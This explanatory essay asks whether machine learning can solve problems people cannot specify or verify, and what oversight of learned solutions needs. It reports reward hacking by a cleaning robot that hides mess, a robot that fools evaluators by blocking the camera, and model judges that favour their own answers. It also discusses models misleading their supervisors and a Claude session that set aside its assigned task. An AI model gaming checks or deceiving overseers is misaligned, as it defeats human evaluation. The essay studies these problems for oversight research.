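# Whether machine learning can solve problems people cannot specify or verify, and what overseeing the solutions requires

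## What it means to specify, find, verify and understand a solution

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which people write a procedure that improves a program, instead of improving the program themselves. It has produced systems that recognise speech, translate between languages and write working software, many of which follow rules that nobody could have written down. For some problems, people may be able neither to state exactly what they want nor to check by hand whether they have got it. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning can solve such problems, and about how anyone relying on the solutions would have to oversee them. They disagree partly because they conflate four activities: specifying a goal, finding a solution, verifying it and understanding why it works.

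### How the four come apart

Specifying a goal means stating precisely, in advance, what will count as success. Finding a solution means getting something that succeeds, by any route, including luck. Verifying a solution means establishing, by any reliable means, that it meets the goal. Understanding a solution means knowing why it works, well enough to predict where it would stop working. Any one of these can be present without the other three.

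Suppose a town council wants paint for its railings that will keep its colour for two hundred years, within a tolerance marked on a colour chart. The goal is clear, but nobody knows of such a paint or how one would work. If a manufacturer offered one, nobody could confirm the claim until the paint had been on the railings for two hundred years.

A person can find a solution without being able to specify, understand or verify it. Suppose a man buys a friend an atlas, and the friend comes to treasure it. The man could not have said beforehand what a good present would be, he does not know why this one was good, and he will never learn that it was, because this friend thanks everyone warmly for every present.

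A person can be able to verify a solution without being able to specify, find or understand one. Almost anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable by sitting in it for half an hour, but very few people could write down the angles and firmness that make it comfortable, build one, or explain why it suits their back when another chair does not.

A physics teacher may understand why an airbag saves lives (it spreads the stopping force over more of the body and over a longer time) without being able to say exactly how hard a crash should set it off, or to build one. She also cannot tell whether the one in her own steering wheel works, because the conclusive test would be to set it off, and it can be used only once.

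The chair example matters most for machine learning because a person who can recognise a good answer can guide a search towards one without defining it.

### How training finds a solution

Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* explains training with the task of recognising cats in photographs. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a photograph as numbers and outputs numbers that stand for "cat" or "not cat". Its behaviour depends on adjustable values called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. At first the outputs are poor. A second function, the objective, measures how far they are from the correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that distance. Repeating such adjustments to improve a score is called optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the model has no correct labels to match.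 It acts, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training finds a solution. People choose the objective, which serves as a specification, though often a rough one. Verification is at best half done when training ends, because a good score on the training examples shows only that the model does well on those examples. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to reach doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, going to doors earns the same reward as going to red things. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which one the agent had learned to do.

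Training a model does not produce an understanding of how it works. A deep network, the layered kind of model behind most current systems, may detect edges in its early layers and faces in its later ones, but these features emerge from the optimisation and nobody writes them in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of today's models as still poorly understood.

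Developers of language models now use three kinds of reinforcement learning, which differ mainly in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to score well with the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model compares the outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced the term, and in its method a list of written principles is the only human oversight. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can do without a reward model, because a checking function gives a reward when an answer is correct and none otherwise.

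According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF came into use mainly for problems that are hard to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, an experiment run with DeepMind's safety team in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot on it, and then showed the person the pairs of clips where its prediction was least certain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

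For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand:

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

The formula also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. It was about as close as two hours of expert work came to specifying a backflip, and a person who could simply recognize one got a better result.

Either people or AI models can do the comparing, and each has drawbacks. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI data are consistent but can carry the same bias into every label. This noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but buying more AI labels will not remove a bias they share.

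The phrase "learned optimiser" causes some confusion in this area. Some researchers use it for a trained network that trains other networks by computing the updates to their parameters, replacing a hand-designed rule. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, built a large one, which took 4,000 months of computing on a specialised chip. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained theirs in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor. They trained their update rule on images of 8 by 8 pixels, and it remained stable when they used it to train a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, a task a million times larger. A person still had to set the step size.

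"Learned optimiser" is used here in its loosest sense, to mean any solution that training has found. A plainer name is "learned solution", meaning an answer, program or model that came from training or automated search and that nobody wrote by hand. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with a narrower case, the mesa-optimiser, which is a trained model that itself searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective inside it. A product of optimisation need not search for anything itself. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in only because somebody searched for a shape that would.

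### Proxies, verifiers and judges

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the goal that people actually have. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its owner wants something like a room that would still please after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Such a check mostly agrees with the real goal, but a robot could pass it by covering the mess with something opaque. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy while failing the goal. The council's paint supplier would also need a proxy, perhaps a few months under strong lamps in place of two centuries of weather.

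A verifier is a procedure, usually automatic, that accepts or rejects a solution. Lambert gives two simple examples. If the question is the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the verifier compares the model's final number with 77. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. A wrong solution can sometimes pass a verifier. For example, a function with those three values hard-coded would pass the Fibonacci test even if it returned nonsense for every other input. The primes verifier has no such gap, because the full answer is a single number and the verifier checks it.

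When nobody can write a verifier, a person or a model has to judge the output instead. Lambert's example is a paragraph explaining opportunity cost, which can be more or less clear, accurate, complete and helpful but has no single correct version. Judges make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the human evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. Lambert also cites studies in which language models acting as judges gave inconsistent ratings and rated their own answers above those of other models.

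### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the research field that tries to improve these checks. The term has two definitions, each describing a different shortage.

Amodei and colleagues introduced scalable oversight as one of five practical safety problems. In their account, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but cannot do so often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle most cases, but the robot cannot keep asking. One framework they suggest is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but its performance on all of them counts. To do well, it has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and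 under what conditions. In this account, the evaluator always answers correctly, and the only constraint is the evaluator's time.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills ...". The aim is to produce labels, rewards and critiques that stay reliable once a model has important knowledge its supervisors lack, or is acting to mislead them. More hours from the same evaluator may not help, because the evaluator can make the same mistake every time. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* argues that RLHF should start to fail at some point, because AI progress makes harder tasks possible without raising the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

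Later writers often merge the two. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight both to the cost of frequent human evaluation and to the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. That question is much closer to the 2022 wording than to the 2016 paper's.

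The difference matters in practice because a laboratory that is short of reviewing hours can hire more reviewers or check a sample, but one whose reviewers cannot follow the work needs a different kind of help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, keep the definitions separate and argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it passes expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, though that depends on what counts as scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* includes Constitutional AI in the field, and Lambert reports that Anthropic uses that method to train its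 Claude models.

### The two positions, and the decisions in between

People who favour relying on learned solutions argue that nobody can write the rules for some problems worth solving, and that for some of those nobody can check the answers by hand either. Training can work without the rules if it has a signal that is right often enough to guide it, and it can then reach solutions that no person would have found. These proponents conclude that requiring a full specification and a human check beforehand is a choice to leave those problems unsolved.

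Those who put oversight first reply that people choose the objective that provides the training signal, and if they choose badly, better training only produces a better solution to the wrong problem. They add that unless somebody measures the outcome and audits the result, a convincing failure looks like a success. Bodkin and colleagues go further, arguing that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

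Both camps can accept the backflip example, because nobody specified the backflip well but a person checked it hundreds of times. Their real disagreements are about problems that have neither a sound verifier nor a competent judge, and about whether people still need to understand a solution once it has passed a good check.

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a particular learned solution meets these disagreements as a run of practical decisions. The order is not rigid (a person who finds that no good check exists may have to go back and change the objective), but it usually goes something like this:

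1. Does the problem call for a learned solution at all, and what will people still have to supply?
2. Is an answer easier to check than to find?
3. What objective should training use if nobody can write down the real goal?
4. Can a formal proof, a set of tests or a measured outcome serve as the check?
5. If none of them can, is there a way to get by with a weak judge or to improve one: by training a stronger system on a weaker supervisor's labels, by breaking the judgement into parts that a person can check, or by giving the judge AI assistance?
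6. What can an inspection of the system itself add when nobody can check its answer?
7. Who will still understand the work well enough to answer for it?
8. Is the evidence, taken together, good enough to rely on the system for this use?

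## Why some problems are given to learned systems, and what people still supply

The case for relying on learned solutions combines claims that several people made at different times and for different purposes. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. People know how to do many things without being able to state the rules they follow.
2. When researchers have built their own knowledge into AI systems, general methods of search and learning have eventually done better.
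3. Training needs only a measure of success, and it can reach programs that nobody could have written.
4. The patterns found in nature are of a kind that a learning algorithm can find.
5. So for some valuable problems a learned solution is the best available, perhaps the only one, and nobody should insist on writing the rules or understanding the answer first.

### Where the premises come from

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." The economist David Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. A programmer has to write down every step of a task, so tasks that people do by judgement or feel, such as naming a bird from a glimpse, were hard to automate for decades. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until written rules were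 enough, as they do in factories, or they could let a machine infer the rules from examples. Autor found researchers divided about the second approach. Some expected machines to match people given more data and computing power, while others expected machines to be right on average but miss the exceptions that matter most.

Polanyi's observation concerns things that people can already do. It explains why nobody could write a program to recognise a face, and why people could supply the labels to train one. It does not apply to problems like predicting the shape of a protein, which people could not do by intuition.

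The claim about hand-built knowledge comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that in four fields, methods that made use of more computing overtook methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Some 20 years later, search combined with learning by self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computing. He argues that built-in knowledge helps during a single research project, when the available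 computing hardly changes, but over a longer period it gets in the way of methods that could use the extra computing.

All four of those fields have an obvious measure of success, such as whether a program wins, whether a transcript matches what somebody said, or whether a label fits the picture. Their history is therefore good evidence about how to find a method, but it provides no evidence about how to choose a goal.

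Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, calls programs found by training "Software 2.0". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy says that people specify an objective, such as classification accuracy, and then search the space of programs for a neural network that does well on it. He now adds that the best predictor of success is whether a machine can verify the result. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* uses noughts and crosses to show why this can work. A poor player could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep whichever won most often. The player would need to know that a strategy takes the moves so far and gives a legal next move, but would not need to know a good strategy.

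Cotra's recipe has four ingredients: a space of candidate programs, a set of training examples, a measure of performance and a search algorithm. When the candidates are neural networks, a theorem guarantees that a large enough one can represent virtually any function. But Cotra points out that the network for a given task might have to be absurdly large, or that training might never find the right settings.

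Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has a reason to expect training to succeed more often than that warning suggests. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary, non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern that can be generated or found in nature. In an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that most things in nature, from cells to planetary orbits, have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, so there is probably a pattern for a network to learn. Once the network has learned it, it can ignore nearly all the possibilities. An average protein, for example, has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, and trying them one by one would take a computer longer than the age of the universe.

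Hassabis's conjecture is very broad. Data can follow a short rule without anyone being able to learn that rule from the data. For example, a short program produces the output of a good cipher, but no practical learner can tell that output from random noise, or the cipher would not be secure. Hassabis could reply that people design ciphers and nature does not, but ciphers still show that some patterns cannot be learned in practice. His own test for choosing problems is also much narrower than the conjecture. He looks for a huge space of combinations, plenty of data or an accurate simulator, and a clear objective to optimise. A problem in nature with no clear objective would fail that test.

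### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the main objection in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that anyone who uses a machine that acts too quickly or irrevocably for people to step in had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the objection in *Human Compatible* (2019). He criticizes the standard way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and a machine pursues it as well as it can. If the objective leaves something out, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell imagines people asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. He proposes building machines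 that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

Wiener and Russell both agree that machines can find solutions that people cannot. Their worry depends on this, because a machine with a badly chosen purpose does little harm if it cannot achieve that purpose. They would accept most of the premises above but still reject the idea that people can leave the specification vague.

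The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that a good solution has to be obscure. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. An algorithm found a short list of rules for the same job that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

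Rudin's rules are also a learned solution, because an algorithm found them. She objects to opacity, and her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and record. No one has found a similarly short set of rules that plays Go well. Still, her result means that anyone who wants to use an opaque model in a court, a bank or a hospital should have to justify it, and somebody should first try to train a transparent one and see how much accuracy is lost.

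### Go

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search by brute force. Its rules determine who has won, so DeepMind started with an objective and a way to check results. Its program AlphaGo learned first from records of games between strong human players and then from games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled professional commentators, some of whom took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a human would play that move.

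Nobody specified AlphaGo's move 37, and nobody watching could have verified that it was the best move on the board. Observers could verify that AlphaGo won the game, which was all its designers had asked it to do. A year later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, using only the rules and self-play, and it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. People still had to define what counted as winning, even though the system no longer needed their games.

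Winning many games is limited evidence that a program plays well, because it covers only the opponents the program has met. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The opponent would have lost to amateurs, but it exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge stones arranged in a ring. A human expert then used the same trick to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

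### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For 50 years, biologists had wanted to predict the shape from the chain. In the body, a protein is thought to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, and a program could in principle search for that shape. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold mainly to reproduce shapes that biologists had already measured. Decades of experiments had produced about 170,000 of them, and measuring a single one could take years.

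The check also came from outside DeepMind. Since 1994, John Moult and his colleagues have run a competition called CASP every two years. The organisers give entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, so entrants cannot train on the answers. To be useful in a laboratory, a prediction had to be accurate to within the width of an atom, with an average error below one ångström. After a decade of little progress, AlphaFold's first version did markedly better in 2018 than earlier entries had. The second version reached atomic accuracy in 2020, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

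The 2020 version of AlphaFold, one of the most celebrated learned solutions in science, does not fit Sutton's lesson neatly. Hassabis calls it a hybrid system because its designers built what they knew about evolution and physics into the architecture and let it learn the rest. A strict reader of *The Bitter Lesson* might predict that some later system will do without that built-in knowledge.

DeepMind has since used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have measured only a tiny fraction of these. A biologist who relies on the prediction for an unmeasured protein is trusting that the protein is similar enough to those in the blind test for the prediction to be as accurate. AlphaFold 2 also predicts only the static, finished shape. It doesn't show how the chain folds into that shape, which many biologists would still like to know.

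### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work produced only slight improvements, so complexity theorists hypothesized that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

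Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, this reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring overheads, so the result matters for theory but not for practical software.

An Anthropic employee was using an internal research version of Claude on open problems in cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions whose security assumes that a related problem is hard. Claude instead developed an algorithm nobody had asked for, which solves the related problem faster than the usual hypothesis allows. The session ran to 16 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic gave the algorithm to two specialists, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska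 Williams, who had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

The two of them then worked out why this one succeeded. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of the model's steps with published results, and derived a new version that can look up single entries of a matrix product on demand. They take full responsibility for the paper, and its main theorems were later checked by computer.

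People had also supplied most of the material. The algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It reaches 3SUM and shortest paths through reductions, which are proofs that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Theorists had built most of these reductions to show that problems were hard. When one problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions gave faster methods for the problems that reduce to it.

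The case challenges the view that people must set the objective, because the model departed from the task it had. Its answer was valuable because theorists had published a standard years earlier that was precise enough for an expert to recognise a refutation on sight. The case also somewhat complicates what Hassabis said in the interview with James Manyika, that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that AI systems did not yet have that kind of creativity. The model chose which question to answer, though it chose one that people had already written down.

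### Never understood, or not understood yet

People who say that a solution is beyond human understanding may mean that nobody understands it yet, or that nobody ever could. The 3SUM result was beyond every human expert until the autumn of 2026, in the sense that none of them had found it, and it did not stay there long. By 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, had a shorter argument with weaker exponents, which they developed with the help of a large group of AI agents. At its centre is an identity that anyone can check with school algebra:

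(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁ + (x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂ + x₁(y₃ − q₁ − q₂) + x₂y₃ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

The right-hand side is the quantity to compute, one entry in the product of two small matrices. The left-hand side takes seven multiplications instead of two, but the identity holds for any x's and y's. Karingula and Lovett choose them so that the first six products also appear in the calculation of many other entries, and only the seventh is specific to this entry. If each shared product is used for k entries, the calculation needs only 6/k shared products per entry, and they take k to be at least 81. The reduction in work comes from applying the method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, which each time halves the remaining work on each entry's own product.

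The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to 1,936 configurations and having a computer check them, which took 1,200 hours. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, a critic called the proof "non-surveyable", meaning that no individual could take in the whole of it. In 1997 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof, *The Four-Colour Theorem*, with 633 configurations, but it still needed a computer.

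Mathematicians understand the method of that proof and could, with enough patience, check any one configuration by hand. They lack a reason for the theorem that is short enough to hold in mind, and there may not be one. Nobody has found one in half a century, which doesn't prove that none exists, but anyone who wanted to understand the proof before using it would have had to wait all that time.

Researchers have tested this more directly in chess by trying to teach people what a machine learned. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was unusual in human games and a second, weaker network could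 learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns and studied AlphaZero's choices in them. All four did better on new positions afterward.

The experiment involved only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also discarded whatever they could not teach to another network, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge but leaves open how much they cannot. Learned solutions need not stay obscure forever, as far as these cases show, but understanding one can take a few weeks or several decades, and nobody can tell in advance how long it will be.

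### Knowing how to solve a problem and knowing what would count

Someone deciding whether to give a particular problem to a learned system does not need all the premises to hold. Hassabis's conjecture is the least certain, but they need only their own problem to be learnable, and they can find that out by trying. After AlphaFold, Sutton's lesson still holds as a strong tendency, but not as a law. Two claims look secure: that people follow rules they cannot state, and that training can reach programs people could not write.

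The conclusion is right about understanding. Biologists would still be waiting if they had insisted on a full account of folding before using any predictions, and a good blind test gave them adequate grounds to proceed without one. But the conclusion is wrong to treat specification the same way. In Go, protein structure and 3SUM, people knew exactly what would count as a solution, even though they did not know how to find one. They had written the rules of the game, measured the shapes or stated the hypotheses before any model produced an answer. These successes also avoided Wiener's worry almost entirely, because the outputs were a move in a game, a predicted shape and a proof, and people could examine the shape and the proof before acting on them.

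Better search does not help when people do not know what would count as a solution. Suppose a city asks a trained system for a transport plan that will still seem wise in 30 years. The planners could not say precisely what a wise plan is, and they might not recognise one if they saw it. Training the system on their approval would produce a plan they approved of, which might not be a wise one. AlphaFold's success would not be a good reason to trust the plan, because AlphaFold learned from 170,000 measured protein structures and was then tested on structures it had never seen. The planners would have no measured answers to train on and no comparable test.

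## Telling which answers are easier to check than to find

Many hard problems, unlike the city planners' problem, have correct answers that almost anyone can recognise, so the solver's trustworthiness matters much less. Generative AI is notoriously unreliable, as Cook writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), but people can tolerate that when checking an answer takes far less effort than producing it. Anyone considering a learned solution therefore needs to know early whether the problem is of this kind.

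### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares how long tasks take to do with how long the results take to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

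Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
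5. The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement and compare it with the best so far. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidates, scores them and builds on the best ones, has worked on this problem. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this type within a few years.

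Andrej Karpathy's version, in the November 2025 passage that Willison reproduced, is about whether an AI system can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt, as a Go program can after a blunder. It also has to be efficient, so that the system can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's list has no equivalent of resettability. A city's choice between trams and buses fails this condition, because a city that has built a tram line can't go back to see how buses would have done.

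Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the proposed benchmarks, or standard tests, and that nearly all the popular ones meet his first four conditions. He also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is a sensible rule of thumb, but nobody has measured how closely ease of training follows ease of checking.

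A user who hears that developers trained a model on verifiable tasks still has to find out whether her own task is verifiable. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates two situations that the word "verifiable" covers. Sometimes the problem a person wants to solve comes with its own check, as when a programming task includes tests. In other cases, only the training problems have a check, because the developers hold an answer key. A model can learn competition mathematics from such a key, but a user with a new problem has no key, and Kim argues that checking a bare final answer is then almost as hard as working it out.

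Wei suggests that a person can make answers easier to check by collecting correct answers or writing thorough test cases beforehand. She can also ask for the derivation along with the answer, which saves her from redoing the work. Kim notes that the derivation adds nothing in principle, because the problem and the answer already determine whether the answer is correct.

### Short certificates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of this idea. It covers yes-or-no questions about an input, such as "does this number have a factor smaller than a million?" A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the number of steps grow no faster than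 some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³.

A problem can be in NP even if finding the certificate is easy. NP includes every problem that a computer can solve quickly, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most theorists believe that NP also contains problems that no computer can solve quickly. Whether it does is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026 (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026).

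The definition of NP also treats "yes" and "no" answers differently. Showing someone a solution to a giant sudoku is enough to convince them that one exists, but convincing them that none exists may require showing that every way of filling it in fails.

Factoring illustrates how large the gap between finding and checking an answer can be. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to find the two primes whose product it is. In *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis (2026) gives both primes, which he found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September 2026. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), according to Eisele, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, lists up to 2,048 processors working at once.

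Checking the result takes one multiplication. Each prime has 135 digits, so the method taught in schools needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, plus some addition, and a laptop does this in a tiny fraction of a second. The last three digits are easy to check by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them and comparing the product with RSA-896, without having to trust Weis, Claude or the software. A bug could have wasted the ten days, but this check would have exposed any wrong factors. It does not confirm how much computing Weis used or how much of the work Claude did, so readers depend on his account for those facts.

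The gap widens as the numbers grow. *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, would take about 35 billion times as much work to factor by the same method. Checking its factors would take only about five times as many digit multiplications. But nobody has proved that factoring can't be done much faster, and the 3SUM result shows that theorists can be wrong about which problems are hard.

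RSA-896 meets Wei's first four conditions but fails the fifth, because a wrong guess at a factor doesn't reveal how close it was. A system therefore couldn't use its wrong guesses to make better ones. Claude's task, however, was to adapt the software, and a programmer can measure every gain in its speed.

Some questions are just as easy to state but seem to have no short certificate. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", where each letter can be true or false. Making A false and B true satisfies it, so those two values are a certificate that the formula has a solution. The problem called #SAT ("sharp-sat") asks how many solutions there are. Here four of the eight combinations work, which a reader can confirm by trying them all. A formula with 300 letters has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so nobody could check a claim that exactly 10⁴⁰ of them work by going through them. Theorists believe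 that no short certificate for such a count exists in general. However, a checker who can question a more powerful solver can in theory settle these problems and every other problem in a class called PSPACE, and debate builds on this result.

### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), thinks many people are wrong to conclude from NP that checking answers is generally easier than finding them. NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so it suggests only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

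His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do. But checking is impossible in general, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing showed in 1936.

One critic replied that a person who asks for something does not have to accept a borderline case. Suppose someone wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches. Measuring it would take precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the person can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt, or ask for a proof.

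Wentworth answered that this would not work against an adversary, who would look for a program that seemed obviously fine and was not. For example, he said, writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's is secure. The critic agreed, since an attacker can hide a weakness in one place and a checker has to look everywhere. But the critic added that once somebody has found a weakness, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by using it to break in. AI systems could therefore search for weaknesses, and people could check what they find. The critic had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought that a layperson could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

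Wentworth was not persuaded, because nobody would know about the tricks that had fooled everyone. Another reader objected that fixing each reported weakness never establishes that none is left. This is the same asymmetry as in NP, since a short certificate can show that a weakness exists but not that none does.

Wentworth also argues that people miss flaws in the things they buy. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find a flaw that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes a person hold their neck at an awkward angle without realising it, and by the time the neck is sore the cause is no longer obvious. Since buyers do not know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

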